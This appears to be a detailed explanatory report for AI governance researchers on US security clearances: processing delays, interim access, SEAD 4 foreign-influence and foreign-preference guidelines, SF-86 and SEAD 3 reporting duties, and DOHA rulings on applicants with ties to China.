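Old computer systems contribute to the wait. DoD began building a replacement in 2016 and planned to finish in 2019, but now expects to complete it in fiscal year 2027. It spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors through fiscal year 2024, and projects another $2.2 billion through 2031. DCSA also hopes to save time with AI, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026).

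### What makes a case slow

An applicant can learn little from an average processing time without knowing how much times vary, and DCSA does not publish that variation. Henderson has urged the agency to post monthly graphs of how long contractor cases take, since applicants now rely on anecdotes from internet forums. He says the figures in NISPPAC's reports are usually four to six months old by the time the reports become public.

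The Council's two averages give a rough idea of how widely investigation times vary. High-risk investigations averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% and 82 days for all cases, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days ((82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1), more than three times as long as the rest. The same calculation gives about 129 days for the slowest tenth of moderate-risk investigations. Adjudication begins only after the investigation and adds to these times.

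According to Henderson, foreign involvement, financial problems, criminal conduct and substance abuse can make a case take far longer than average. Foreign involvement is the most likely of these to affect AI governance researchers as a group, because their field is international. A researcher may have studied abroad, attended conferences in several countries and written papers with foreign colleagues. An investigator may need to find out who the researcher's foreign contacts are, whom they work for and how close the relationships are, often without access to records in the other country. Travel can also raise questions about who paid and whom the applicant met. There appears to be no published figure for how many days foreign ties add.

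These cases also benefit least from recent improvements. In 2025, the government's automated service approved more than 102,000 simple cases and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 per case, but files with unresolved questions about foreign contacts do not qualify. DCSA's effort to close straightforward cases first can likewise lower the average wait without helping an applicant with close family abroad.

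Some delays come from errors in the submission rather than the applicant's background. In April to June 2026, investigators sent back 2.9% of submissions for problems such as missing fingerprints, incomplete forms or a request for the wrong level of investigation. Each took an average of 12.5 days to fix. The error rate can be much higher at an agency's own first review. DCSA officials told GAO that they found errors in 5% of applications, while US Agency for International Development officials found them in half.

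According to Jones, there is no published figure for how long SCI approval takes, so even the 243-day average may understate the wait for the many AI posts that require SCI access.

### Starting before the vetting is complete

The Council estimates that about 80% of workers undergoing vetting start work on a preliminary determination, before the final decision. In April to June 2026, preliminary determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 days for moderate-risk ones. Thirteen agencies issued more than 144,000 of these determinations in 2025, saving an estimated 132 days per case.

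The 80% figure is uncertain because only about half of agencies supplied data, and the Council cannot properly audit what they sent. It also covers many people who will never see classified information. Preliminary determinations jumped in mid-2026 partly because the Agriculture Department tripled its number for Tier 1 jobs, the lowest-risk category.

A preliminary determination helps less when the work is classified, because a new employee without an interim clearance can only complete training and work on public material. An export-control analyst could read company filings in the first months, but not the intelligence on a buyer. Some employers do not allow even training or public work at this stage, as in Commerce's advertisement for an export-compliance specialist.

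Jones also describes limits on interim clearances for contractors. The government may grant one only if it has found no adverse information that calls the person's eligibility into question, so an applicant with complicated foreign ties may not get one. An interim clearance normally lasts no more than a year, and the holder cannot appeal if the government withdraws it. Whoever controls particular SCI decides separately whether an interim holder may see it. Even someone with an interim Top Secret clearance needs a final Secret determination to see nuclear weapons information, which could delay the work of a person hired to test AI models for nuclear risks.

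Partial checks also carry a security risk, because the government lets someone in before investigators have spoken to former colleagues or followed up on anything unusual. Agencies can manage that risk for a worker who handles only public documents. The risk is greater for someone who could copy an intelligence file on their second day, which is a good reason to make interim access to classified material harder to get than permission to start unclassified work.

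### What the wait costs

The loss is greatest in short appointments. Suppose a researcher takes a 12-month fellowship that requires a Top Secret clearance, and the sponsor opens the case on the first day. If the case takes 243 days, the average for contractors, the researcher has 122 days left for classified work, a third of the fellowship. A Secret clearance that took the average of 197 days would leave 168 days. If the investigation took 217 days, as in the slowest tenth of high-risk cases, and the other two stages took the average time for contractors, only two days would remain. The fellow could do unclassified work in the meantime, but might have joined mainly to learn how officials use intelligence in AI policy.

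Such delays do more harm because AI develops quickly. The June 2026 executive order allows for 30 days of early access to a new model, and an average Top Secret case takes eight times as long. An agency that discovers it needs another specialist therefore cannot clear an outsider in time for that model, or probably for the next one.

Long waits also add to the advantage of people who already hold clearances. DoD takes about two days on average to accept an already vetted person from another part of the department. Jones advises employers that the fastest way to fill an urgent vacancy is often to avoid sponsoring anyone new. Federal rules forbid contractors to build up a reserve of cleared employees, so they cannot clear spare candidates in advance.

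In September, about 250 people whom CISA had already screened and hired were awaiting clearance, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). In late June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised to fill about 600 vacancies at the agency. If all 250 count toward that total, clearances were delaying about two-fifths of the promised hires. It is unclear how long they had been waiting or how many could do unclassified work in the meantime.

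Contractors lose money when employees cannot start classified work. Jeff Spinnanger, who represents DoD on NISPPAC, told a meeting in March that an Air Force pilot program had cut the time it takes to bring contractor staff into SCI work by 60–80%. He estimated that this let companies bill about $100 million more a year. A small AI research group new to classified contracts may also have to wait for a secure place to work. Contractors at the same meeting said facility approvals were taking 12 to 18 months.

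Some of the waiting time improves security. Interviewing people who know the applicant and following up on a debt or a foreign contact can take weeks, and a rushed investigator may miss something. But the time a file spends waiting for an adjudicator doesn't make anyone safer. Contractors' Top Secret cases now spend 126 days in adjudication, while high-risk cases across the government averaged 40 days at that stage in mid-2025. The two figures cover different cases, but the gap suggests that much of the contractors' wait is time in a queue, which DCSA could shorten without weakening any check.

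The fall in investigation time from 157 days to 67 may reflect better management, less thorough checking or both, and the government publishes no measure of quality that would show which. GAO found that the Director of National Intelligence's office assessed agencies' progress on timeliness but not on its other performance goals.

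## How are foreign contacts, travel and dual citizenship judged?

Adjudicators judge ties abroad mainly under two of SEAD 4's guidelines, B (foreign influence) and C (foreign preference). Guideline B probably affects more AI governance researchers than C, and it can count against people who have done nothing wrong. For example, an adjudicator may want to know about a brother who lives in Berlin.

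### Foreign influence: Guideline B

The Security Executive Agent says in SEAD 4 that foreign ties are a concern because they may divide a person's allegiance or let someone manipulate or coerce the person into helping a foreign interest. Even a loyal official can be coerced if a foreign government threatens their parents. Adjudicators also consider the country involved, including whether it has a record of targeting US citizens to obtain secrets and whether it poses a terrorism risk.

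Nine conditions can raise a concern. The most important for researchers is contact with a relative, friend, colleague or other person who is a citizen or resident of a foreign country, if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, pressure or coercion. This can include an American friend who lives abroad. SEAD 4 does not define "heightened risk", but the phrase implies that a foreign friendship is not enough by itself. An adjudicator needs a further reason for concern, such as a friend's job in a foreign ministry or ties to a country that spies heavily on the United States.

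The same test applies to anyone who shares the applicant's home, whatever their citizenship. Other conditions cover substantial property or business interests abroad, ties that might tempt the applicant to pass on information or technology, and failure to disclose foreign ties when required. The rest cover unauthorized association with foreign intelligence services, signs that foreigners are trying to make the applicant vulnerable, risky conduct (especially abroad), and counterintelligence information about the applicant. The counterintelligence information may be classified, so the applicant may not know exactly what the concern is.

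Six conditions can mitigate these concerns:

- The relationship, the country and the foreign person's position make it unlikely that the applicant will have to choose between a foreign interest and the United States.
- The applicant has no conflict of interest, because the foreign loyalty is minimal or the applicant's ties to the United States are deep and longstanding.
- The contact is so casual and infrequent that it creates little risk.
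- The contact is on US government business, or the head of the agency has approved it.
- The applicant has promptly followed an agency's rules on reporting foreign contacts.
- The foreign property or investment is too small or routine to cause a conflict or give anyone leverage.

Applicants from universities and think tanks can rarely cite official approval or prompt reporting of their foreign contacts, because they had no agency to approve the contacts or receive the reports. They also cannot describe a parent or partner as a casual contact. An applicant with close family abroad therefore has to rely mainly on who those relatives are, where they live, and the strength of the applicant's own ties to the United States.

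### Foreign preference: Guideline C

Guideline C applies when someone's actions suggest they prefer another country to the United States. Possible signs include applying for another citizenship, failing to disclose a foreign passport, and entering or leaving the United States without using a US passport. They also include serving foreign interests against US national security, illegally using a foreign citizenship to protect assets abroad, and taking steps to give up US citizenship.

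The list also includes taking or seeking a job with a foreign government, which matters for AI researchers because some governments now run AI institutes. An American who applied to Britain's AI Security Institute would be covered, even if the institute rejected them. The concern would probably be easy to mitigate, since one mitigating condition is that the foreign country poses a low security risk.

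Other mitigating conditions concern citizenship. It can help an applicant if their foreign citizenship does not conflict with US security, if it came only from birth or parentage, or if they are willing to renounce it. It also helps if they used their foreign rights before becoming a US citizen, or if using them raises no security concern. Foreign civil or military service may be acceptable if US law authorized it, and any activity may be acceptable if an agency head approved it beforehand.

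### What applicants must report

The SF-86, formally the Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016), covers foreign ties in several sections with different time limits.

| Subject | What the applicant reports | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Immediate family and in-laws, with foreign relatives' employers and any government, military or intelligence links | No limit |
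| Foreign contacts | Foreigners with whom the applicant has "close and/or continuing" contact | 7 years |
| Property and money | Foreign real estate, bank accounts, companies and investments, including those of a spouse, cohabitant or dependent child | Ever |
| Foreign benefits | Educational, medical, retirement or welfare benefits from a foreign country | 7 years, plus future eligibility |
| Financial support | Money given to any foreign national | Ever |
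| Professional activity | Advice to people at foreign organizations, job offers from foreigners, joint ventures, and sponsorship of a foreigner's move to the US | 7 years |
| Conferences | Conferences, seminars and meetings outside the US, and later contact with foreigners as a result | 7 years |
| Foreign governments | Contact with officials or embassies, and requests for advice, including those involving immediate family | 7 years |
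| Foreign politics | Voting in a foreign election or holding political office abroad | Ever |
| Travel | All trips abroad that were not solely for US government business | 7 years |

Applicants do not have to report routine visa applications for travel on a US passport, or mutual funds that trade on a US exchange. For each trip, they give the dates and purpose, and say whether police or security officials questioned them or anyone took an undue interest in their job. In its guide to common mistakes on the form, DCSA reminds applicants to include day trips to Canada and Mexico. Applicants list their homes, schools and jobs from the past ten years, so they would still report a fellowship in Oxford nine years ago, but not the flight there.

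Some of the professional questions are very broad if taken literally. The question about job offers covers any offer from a foreign national, wherever it was made, so a research post offered by a Canadian professor at Stanford would count. Applicants must also list advice or support they gave to people associated with foreign organizations, which might include commenting informally on a draft for someone at a British think tank.

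### Who counts as a "close and/or continuing" contact?

Based on the form's wording, ClearanceJobs (2018) says an applicant must list a foreigner only if the relationship meets four conditions. The contact must be close, continuing or both, involve the applicant or the applicant's spouse or cohabitant, fall within the last seven years, and include a bond of affection, influence, common interests or obligation. Fleeting encounters and ordinary business transactions do not qualify.

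The first and last tests leave a lot to judgment. DCSA's guide tells applicants to include close friends they seldom see, but ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed?* (2019) acknowledges that what counts as a bond of affection or influence is subjective. "Common interests" is even harder for researchers to apply, because it could describe almost everyone in their field. A German colleague who has exchanged drafts with the applicant every few months for years probably belongs on the list, but one who spoke on a panel with the applicant once does not. Many contacts fall between these two cases, such as people who reply to the applicant's posts, and the applicant to theirs, and who have dinner with the applicant at the same conference every year.

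Advice to applicants does not always match the form. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Security Clearance Information*, a guide for students, suggests that students keep a record of any foreigner they have added on social media. It also says applicants must report ten years of travel, although the form asks for seven.

Dual US citizens and naturalized Americans are not foreign nationals, as Walsh and colleagues explain. But DCSA tells applicants to list anyone who met the criteria at some point in the past seven years, even if that person has since become a US citizen. An applicant would therefore list a close colleague who naturalized last year, but not one who naturalized ten years ago.

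Listing a doubtful contact may create more work for the investigator, but omitting one can look like concealment. Walsh and colleagues advise that applicants who are missing details should usually say so on the form instead of contacting the person to get them.

The new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire should make this easier. According to Federal News Network, its foreign-contacts question covers only romantic partners, people the applicant feels affection for or has obligations to, and people who know something that others could use to influence the applicant. OPM changed the foreign questions after the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, complained that many had not been substantively updated for decades. Since the new wording does not mention common interests, most professional acquaintances would probably not need to be listed. For now, new applicants still face the SF-86's broader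 question.

### Reporting duties after clearance

The Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), known as SEAD 3, requires people who have access to classified information or hold sensitive posts to keep reporting foreign ties. Before a private trip abroad, they normally have to submit an itinerary and get approval. They must include any foreign traveling companions and planned contacts with foreign citizens, companies or governments. They must report any change of route within five business days of returning, and the same deadline applies to unplanned day trips to Canada or Mexico. An agency can refuse a trip it considers too risky, and an employee who goes anyway may lose their clearance.

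Clearance holders must also report three kinds of unofficial contact:

- contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service
- a continuing relationship with a foreigner that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy
- any contact with a foreigner that involves exchanging personal information.

They do not have to report limited or casual public contact. Once they have reported a relationship, they need to update the agency only if the relationship changes significantly.

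Further reporting duties depend on the clearance level. People with Secret access must report applying for a foreign citizenship and having or using a foreign passport. Those with Top Secret access must also report foreign businesses, bank accounts and property, votes in foreign elections and the adoption of a foreign child. They must report marriages, cohabitants and any foreign housemate who stays for more than 30 days.

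SEAD 3 does not define "personal information". Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer and investigator, notes on ClearanceJobs that DoD's guidance covers anything a person would not willingly make public or expect the public to see. Bigley asks whether that includes a business card with a direct phone number. If it does, a cleared researcher could have dozens of contacts to report after a single conference. Bigley has also seen security officers insist that people with Secret clearances report a marriage, although SEAD 3 requires this only at Top Secret.

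Contractors have had to report foreign travel since August 2022. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* acknowledges that this is a large task, because the rules cover more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 sites. According to a presentation by FISWG, a Florida industrial-security group, the duties also apply to people whose clearances are still being processed. A think-tank researcher waiting to join a classified project may therefore have to report a holiday abroad. The Department of Commerce's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified NSI* applies similar duties to the department's staff, including those at BIS.

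These reports let an agency warn travelers about how foreign intelligence services approach visitors, and may help it notice that several employees have met the same unusually curious stranger. Researchers lose some privacy and spontaneity. Approval may take too long for them to accept an invitation to speak abroad at a few days' notice.

### How the rules apply to a researcher's life

A co-author abroad is rarely a serious problem if they work at an ordinary university in a friendly country. The concern is greater if they work for a foreign government or defense company, or if the joint research overlaps with technology the applicant would handle in the new job. An adjudicator might then ask whether the applicant would be tempted to share information to help a colleague.

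Relationships that follow from a conference abroad may be a security concern, but attending the conference is not one in itself. Someone who went to one conference and then spent two years writing a paper with a foreign official has much more to explain than someone who went to six and kept in touch with nobody, who has only the events and travel to report.

Researchers sometimes meet foreign experts privately to discuss AI policy. These meetings are often called "Track 2" diplomacy because the participants don't speak for their governments. A single meeting can be reportable under the questions on conferences, foreign officials and requests for advice. The same people also tend to meet repeatedly to build trust, which creates continuing contacts. If a US agency sent the researcher, the mitigating condition for government business may apply. A researcher who went on behalf of a nonprofit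 has to rely on the nature of the relationships instead, which is harder if the foreign experts work for a rival government.

**Grants and salaries.** The foreign-activity questions don't mention research grants by name, so where an applicant reports a payment depends on what it was for. A salary from a foreign university belongs in the employment history, a consulting fee may belong under advice to a foreign organization, and a foreign government's scholarship may count as an educational benefit. Applicants who report a benefit from a foreign country must also state whether they owe that country anything in return. A completed fellowship at a Canadian university should be easier to explain than an ongoing retainer from a foreign ministry.

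**Housemates and partners.** A foreign housemate who only splits the rent may not be a close contact, but one who is also a friend probably is. Partners matter more because of the affection involved. Applicants must also report the foreign accounts and property of a spouse or cohabitant, so a researcher with no assets abroad may have to disclose a partner's apartment in Lisbon.

**Years abroad.** Living abroad can delay a case even if none of the applicant's contacts is worrying. William Henderson, the retired investigator, told ClearanceJobs that the government has to be able to investigate at least the past five years. It is a problem if a former supervisor is in Taiwan and investigators cannot interview them. Henderson advises people who worked overseas for a US company to name someone in the United States who can confirm the job.

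### An invented case from a friendly country

Hannah, an imaginary American researcher, has an offer for a DoD policy job that requires a Top Secret clearance. She was born in Ohio, where her parents still live. Four years ago she took a one-year master's degree in London, and she has since worked at a think tank in Washington. An adjudicator might assess her British ties as follows.

| Entry on Hannah's form | Likely concern | Likely mitigation |
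|---|---|---|
| Tom, her British partner, an architect who lives with her | Someone could put pressure on her through him | Britain is an ally, Tom has no government ties, and her family and career are in the US |
| Priya, a British friend from her course who now works at the AI Security Institute; they message weekly | Priya works for a foreign government on the same subject and might want to know about Hannah's work | A damaging conflict with an ally is unlikely, and they were friends before Priya took the job |
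| A co-author at a British university; they finished their paper two years ago and email twice a year | A continuing professional relationship | Contact is now casual and infrequent |
| Two conferences, in London and Paris | Relationships with people she met there | A few brief emails afterward and nothing more |
| A British government scholarship for her degree | A sense of obligation to Britain | The payments have ended and she owes nothing |
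| A British bank account containing £1,500 | A financial interest abroad | The sum is too small to give anyone leverage |

The adjudicator would probably find Hannah eligible if nothing else in her file raised a concern. Tom is her closest foreign tie, but Priya may prompt more questions because she works for a foreign government in Hannah's own field. Weekly messages are too frequent to count as casual contact, so Hannah would have to rely on Britain's relationship with the United States and on her own ties at home. In an interview, she could explain how she and Priya met, what they talk about and whether Priya has ever asked about the DoD job. The case would be harder if Priya had started asking what DoD planned to do about AI, because SEAD 4 treats foreigners' attempts to make an applicant vulnerable as a separate concern.

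With Top Secret access, Hannah would have to report a marriage to Tom and would normally need approval before spending Christmas with his family in Leeds. Her case would have been far harder if the same people had lived in China and worked for similar institutions there.

### Dual and naturalized citizens

Under the general rules, dual citizenship does not disqualify an American from holding a clearance, whichever countries are involved. Walsh and colleagues state that the government has no country blacklist. Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator can hold dual citizenship against someone only if there is an objective sign of concealment or of conflict with US interests. The same applies to using the rights of a foreign citizenship or seeking recognition of one. Applying for a second citizenship may therefore prompt questions, but is not enough on its own to justify a refusal.

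SEAD 4 does not require dual citizens to renounce their other citizenship or surrender a foreign passport. Before 2017, some agencies, including DoD, required one or the other. ClearanceJobs explains that officials often saw renunciation as impractical, or even counterproductive for counterintelligence. One likely reason is that suddenly giving up a citizenship may alert the other government to the person's new job. Dual citizens should still disclose their foreign passport and use their US passport when entering or leaving the United States.

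How a person acquired the second citizenship also matters. *Security Clearance Issues for Dual Citizens*, a guide from the law firm Tully Rinckey, distinguishes citizenship by descent from citizenship that someone seeks as an adult. Its example is Canada's Bill C-3, which automatically made some people citizens through their ancestry. A clearance holder who applies to have that citizenship recognized should still report the application.

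Individual agencies may set further conditions for dual citizens. According to DCSA's *FAQs*, dual citizens may apply for jobs at DCSA itself, but any questions about loyalty or foreign preference must be resolved before they can get a clearance.

Some critics want a stricter rule. In a report for the Center for Immigration Studies (2025), which favors lower immigration, State Department attorney Nick Pietrowicz urges Congress to bar dual citizens from classified information. He argues that current vetting handles the risks inconsistently. A ban would be more predictable and would spare adjudicators some difficult judgments. But it would exclude someone who had inherited Canadian citizenship and never used it. It would also still allow the government to clear a person with only a US passport whose whole family lived under a hostile government, a risk that Guideline B addresses more directly.

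Naturalized citizens go through the same process as people born in the United States. According to ClearanceJobs' *Naturalized citizens and personnel security clearances*, naturalized citizens are likely to face more questions about foreign influence and preference, but they may be able to mitigate concerns even about close family overseas. SEAD 4 forbids discrimination by national origin, but adjudicators must still consider where an applicant's relatives live. Two naturalized citizens with equally close families and clean records can therefore get different decisions if their relatives live in different countries.

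## Why do ties to China weigh so heavily?

An American with parents in Chengdu has to prove far more to get a clearance than one with parents in Leeds, although both fill in the same SF-86 and adjudicators assess both under Guideline B. Judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) treat China as hostile to US security, and DOHA's Appeal Board holds that anyone with relatives in a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. That phrase does not appear in SEAD 4. The Board developed the rule over more than twenty years of individual appeals.

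### How the country changes the test

A contested contractor case begins when DoD sends the applicant a Statement of Reasons, which lists the facts that stand in the way of a clearance. If the applicant asks for a hearing, a DoD lawyer presents those facts to a judge. In a China case, the lawyer also asks the judge to take administrative notice of facts about the country, which means accepting them from official reports without hearing witnesses. Ross (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 22-02129*, received a 13-page summary backed by 21 government documents. (ISCR stands for Industrial Security Clearance Review, the program for contractors' staff.)

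In *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, Harvey (2026) accepted facts about Chinese cyberattacks, theft of trade secrets, recruitment of former Western military personnel and a national strategy to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The facts also covered exit bans, which Chinese authorities use to stop people, including US citizens, from leaving the country.

Such facts matter at two stages. The government must first show that the applicant's foreign tie creates a "heightened risk", one greater than the normal risk of having family under a foreign government. Foreman, in *ISCR Case No. 18-00966*, called this "a relatively low standard" and found that China's record of espionage met it. Judges also presume that people feel affection or obligation toward their immediate family and their spouse's. An applicant who has an ordinary relationship with parents in China can therefore almost never end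 the case at this stage.

The applicant must then show that the tie is not a security problem. The worse the country's record, the more evidence the applicant needs.

Applicants can dispute the official facts, but it is hard to succeed. In DOHA's *Case No. 15-04389* (2017), an applicant objected that none of the government's examples showed China targeting US citizens with relatives there. Later summaries addressed that point, and the one that Foreman accepted described Americans of Chinese ancestry with family in China as "prime intelligence targets".

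Judges do not always keep the summaries up to date. Ross's December 2025 decision describes China's economy as growing at about 10% a year, a rate it has not approached for well over a decade. A 2012 decision contains almost the same sentence. The growth rate doesn't affect anyone's clearance, but the repetition suggests that some of this material is copied from case to case without much checking.

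### Where the heavier burden comes from

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court gave relatives in a hostile country as an example of why the government might refuse a clearance to someone who had done nothing wrong. The Appeal Board of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals turned the example into a rule. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the Board traced the "very heavy burden" to *ISCR Case No. 01-26893* (2002), where it had reasoned that people sometimes betray secrets because someone threatens a person they love, even when their relatives have no link to the foreign government.

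The Board's wording for the burden varied for some years. It wrote of a "heavy burden" in December 2007 and quoted those words in DOHA's *Case No. 07-13209* (2008). In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 06-25202* (2008), it applied the same burden to immediate family and reversed a judge who had granted a clearance. By DOHA's *Case No. 10-09986* (2011), the Board was again calling the burden "very heavy". The applicant in that case had argued that Iran had never targeted him or his wife.

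In a 2013 decision quoted in *ISCR Case No. 16-03625* (Lynch, 2018), the Board applied this reasoning to China and held that the country's history of spying on the United States was enough to put a heavy burden on the applicant. In DOHA's *Case No. 15-00528* (2017), a woman argued that her calls to her parents in China were casual and her visits purely personal. The Board answered that judges must also weigh the nature of the foreign government, its history of intelligence gathering and its human-rights record.

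The most important ruling for China specialists is probably *ISCR Case No. 17-04208* (2019), from DOHA's Appeal Board. A judge had cleared a woman with parents in Hong Kong, partly because of the city's British history and autonomy, and had described China as a competitor of the United States, not an enemy. The Board reversed his decision. It held that a country counts as hostile if its policies "consistently threaten U.S. national security", even without military conflict, and that judges must consider Hong Kong as it is now. It also accepted the DoD lawyer's argument that official statements about national security bind DOHA's judges, which leaves them little room to take a milder view of China than the government does.

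According to another ruling by the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, applicants face an even heavier burden when they are close to relatives whom the Chinese government has already targeted for political reasons. A researcher whose parents are dissidents may have more reason than most to oppose that government, but the government also has an obvious way to hurt the researcher through them.

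These rulings govern DOHA's judges. Adjudicators at Commerce or the CIA apply the same SEAD 4 guidelines, but they do not publish comparable decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they follow the Board.

### Six contested cases

Six decisions show how the burden works in practice. One, *ISCR Case No. 20-01188* (Matchinski, 2022), concerns an American who married into a Chinese family. Another, *ISCR Case No. 11-05102* (Duffy), concerns an engineer who once taught at Chinese universities.

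| Decision | Applicant | People in China | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy, 2012 | Chinese-born engineer, US citizen since 2008 | Parents, siblings, in-laws, former colleagues | Monthly calls to parents; one colleague about once a year | Denied |
| Lynch, 2018 | Chinese-born company founder, in the US since 1985 | Father, aged 90, and two sisters | Texts with sisters most weeks; visits almost every year | Denied |
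| Foreman, 2018 | US-born cybersecurity scientist, cleared since 2009 | Wife's parents | Long family visits; little shared language | Denied |
| Matchinski, 2022 | US-born systems engineer, cleared since 2011 | Wife's parents and siblings | None of his own since 2019; wife calls her parents every week or two | Denied |
| Appeal Board, DOHA, February 2026 | Man married to a Chinese-born US citizen | Wife's parents, aunts, cousins and a friend | Wife calls her parents about monthly | Granted, then reversed |
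| Harvey, July 2026 | Chinese-born engineer, US citizen since 2022 | Parents | Calls or texts once or twice a week | Denied |

Harvey's case shows how little relatives need to have done to count against an applicant. The applicant was an engineer whose mother had been a hospital receptionist. His father, a former clerk at a government agency, had retired after a stroke. They talked with their son about food and health. Harvey reasoned that the Chinese government could pressure the son by stopping his parents' pension or other benefits, if they received any. Their obscurity did not help him, because the Appeal Board does not accept it as a measure of risk. Harvey praised the applicant's character and stressed that nobody had accused him of disloyalty.

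The applicants in Foreman's and Matchinski's cases had no Chinese relatives of their own. Matchinski accepted that her applicant had infrequent contact with his in-laws and deep ties to the United States. He still lost his case because he loved his wife, who loved her parents in turn. His wife planned to visit them again, probably with the couple's children. Two of the wife's brothers had also married women who had worked on radar or satellite control for institutions linked to the Chinese military or government.

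Foreman was concerned about the applicant's father-in-law, a retired senior police officer and Communist Party member. The applicant knew almost nothing about whether he still had links to the state. The applicant's wife did not testify, so Foreman could not judge her loyalties for himself.

Reducing contact with relatives rarely solves the problem. In the Appeal Board's case of February 2026, the wife had spoken to her parents every week or two but cut back to about once a month to help her husband keep his job. The Board gave the change little weight because the relationship was the same. It also noted that she and her two cousins "were raised as sisters" and that she spoke to one of them every week. In an earlier ruling that Harvey cites, the Board treated contact every two or three months as frequent. An applicant would gain little by contacting their parents less often for a year, and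 might look calculating.

### When judges have said yes

Judges do clear people with family in China, but DoD can appeal, and the Appeal Board has reversed several of these grants, including three between February and August 2019. The first was DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 17-03450* (2019). In the second, DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 14-02149* (2019), the Board found that the judge had wrongly expected the government to prove things the applicant had to disprove. The third was the Hong Kong case. Harvey also cites a February 2026 reversal involving an applicant whose parents were in Taiwan, which is a US partner, so close family elsewhere in the region can cause difficulty too.

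Two older grants show what has persuaded judges:

- In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 03-25058* (2005), the applicant's parents and grandmother lived in Hong Kong. The judge found "convincing evidence" that these particular relatives posed no security risk.
- In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 06-26148* (2007), the country was Iran, which is also hostile under the Board's rule. The engineer had renounced his Iranian citizenship and had little contact with his family there. He had also protected classified information for years in the same circumstances, and the Iranian government had never approached his relatives.

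A long record of handling secrets seems to have helped a great deal in the Iranian case, and a first-time applicant from a think tank has no such record. Even a long record doesn't guarantee a clearance, since both Foreman's and Matchinski's applicants had held clearances for years. The Hong Kong grant is a weak precedent today because it came 14 years before the Board told judges to assess the city under current conditions.

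The surest way to remove a concern is for the relatives to leave China. The Statement of Reasons for Harvey's applicant listed four relatives. Two of them, his wife's parents, had moved to the United States in 2024 and 2025 and become permanent residents, and Harvey decided the concerns about both in the applicant's favor. But few applicants can arrange this, and elderly parents may not want to go.

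These cases don't show how often people with ties to China get a clearance, because DOHA publishes only contested cases. That leaves out people whom DCSA cleared without a dispute, people who withdrew, and people who never found a sponsor. Most of the applicants in these cases worked for contractors and had close family in China, and many were engineers. An American-born policy analyst who spent two years in Beijing and has no relatives there might never need a hearing.

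### Which ties matter for a China specialist?

People who study Chinese AI policy may have lived in China, earned a degree there, accepted a scholarship or interviewed officials. The published decisions cover only some of these ties.

| Tie | What the decisions show | Basis for applying it to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Parents or siblings in China | The main obstacle for Harvey, Lynch and Duffy | Direct |
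| Chinese spouse | In-laws can defeat an application even if the applicant shares little or no language with them (Matchinski, Foreman) | Direct |
| Academic colleagues in China | Duffy counted contact as rare as once a year | Direct, but one old case |
| Visits to China | A concern in itself for Foreman; background only for Harvey | Direct, but inconsistent |
| Years of residence | Judges weigh them against years in the US | Partly inference |
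| Degree from a Chinese university | Mentioned, but not an allegation | Partly inference |
| Chinese state funding | Mentioned by Duffy, but not an allegation | Partly inference |
| Interviews with officials | Not addressed | Inference |
| Work for a firm under US trade restrictions | Not addressed | Inference |

**Study and funding.** Duffy's applicant is the closest of the six to an academic. The Chinese government had paid for his education and expected him to work at Chinese universities for five years in return. He left early, so it fined him $10,000 and seized his home. DoD's lawyers listed his relatives, his gifts to them, his former colleagues and his Chinese passport as concerns, but not his degrees or the funding. They also didn't list the Chinese degrees of Harvey's applicant. A degree from Tsinghua University is therefore unlikely to disqualify an applicant by itself. A scholarship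 with an unfinished obligation would be harder to explain than one that ended years ago.

**Colleagues.** While visiting his parents in 2007, the same engineer lectured to graduate students about his own published work at the invitation of a former colleague. The two men had since fallen almost out of touch, but Duffy still included the colleague among the contacts that China could exploit. Duffy decided the case mainly on family ties, so it is unclear whether this friendship would have mattered on its own.

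The closest case to a policy specialist's concerns Syria. In *ISCR Case No. 24-01091*, Harvey (2025) refused a clearance to a US citizen who had applied to be a program and policy adviser. She had a Syrian law degree and had worked in Syria for nine years, mostly for the United Nations. DoD listed as concerns her husband's citizenship and former government job, her parents and sister in Syria, two apartments, and her own work for an allied country's embassy, but not her degree or her nine years of work in Syria. The people and property she was still connected to mattered more than her time in the country.

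Foreman treated his applicant's trips to China as a separate concern because they exposed the applicant to surveillance, searches and possible arrest. One trip included a forum for computer scientists. Harvey's applicant had visited China four times since 2018, but DoD did not raise those visits as a concern. A researcher who travels to China regularly cannot predict which approach an adjudicator will take.

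No decision described here concerns a researcher who interviewed Chinese officials. A single recorded interview for a published paper is probably easy to explain. Regular private conversations with one official are harder to explain, because the official may be reporting on the researcher and may expect information in return. Work for a company under US trade restrictions, such as a Chinese chip designer that American firms need a license to supply, would raise similar questions. An adjudicator would presumably ask what the applicant did there, whether the company still pays them, and who from the company is still in touch.

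Hannah, the hypothetical applicant with a British partner, can illustrate how each additional tie to China makes clearance harder. If she had done her master's in Beijing and come home single, she would have several contacts and trips to explain, but might well be cleared. If she had returned with a Chinese partner whose parents still lived there, she would face almost the same burden as Matchinski's engineer. A Chinese friend who worked at a state AI institute and messaged her every week would be a serious problem even without the partner.

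### The security case for strictness

Chinese intelligence services recruit Americans, including people interested in policy, and some approaches begin with the sort of invitation that researchers often receive. Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American living in Shanghai after college, answered an advertisement for someone to write political papers. Chinese intelligence officers befriended him and eventually paid him $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and the CIA. He got neither job, and pleaded guilty in 2010. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, heard from a recruiter on LinkedIn in 2017 and then met a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank. A jury convicted Mallory of espionage offenses in 2018, and he received a 20-year sentence.

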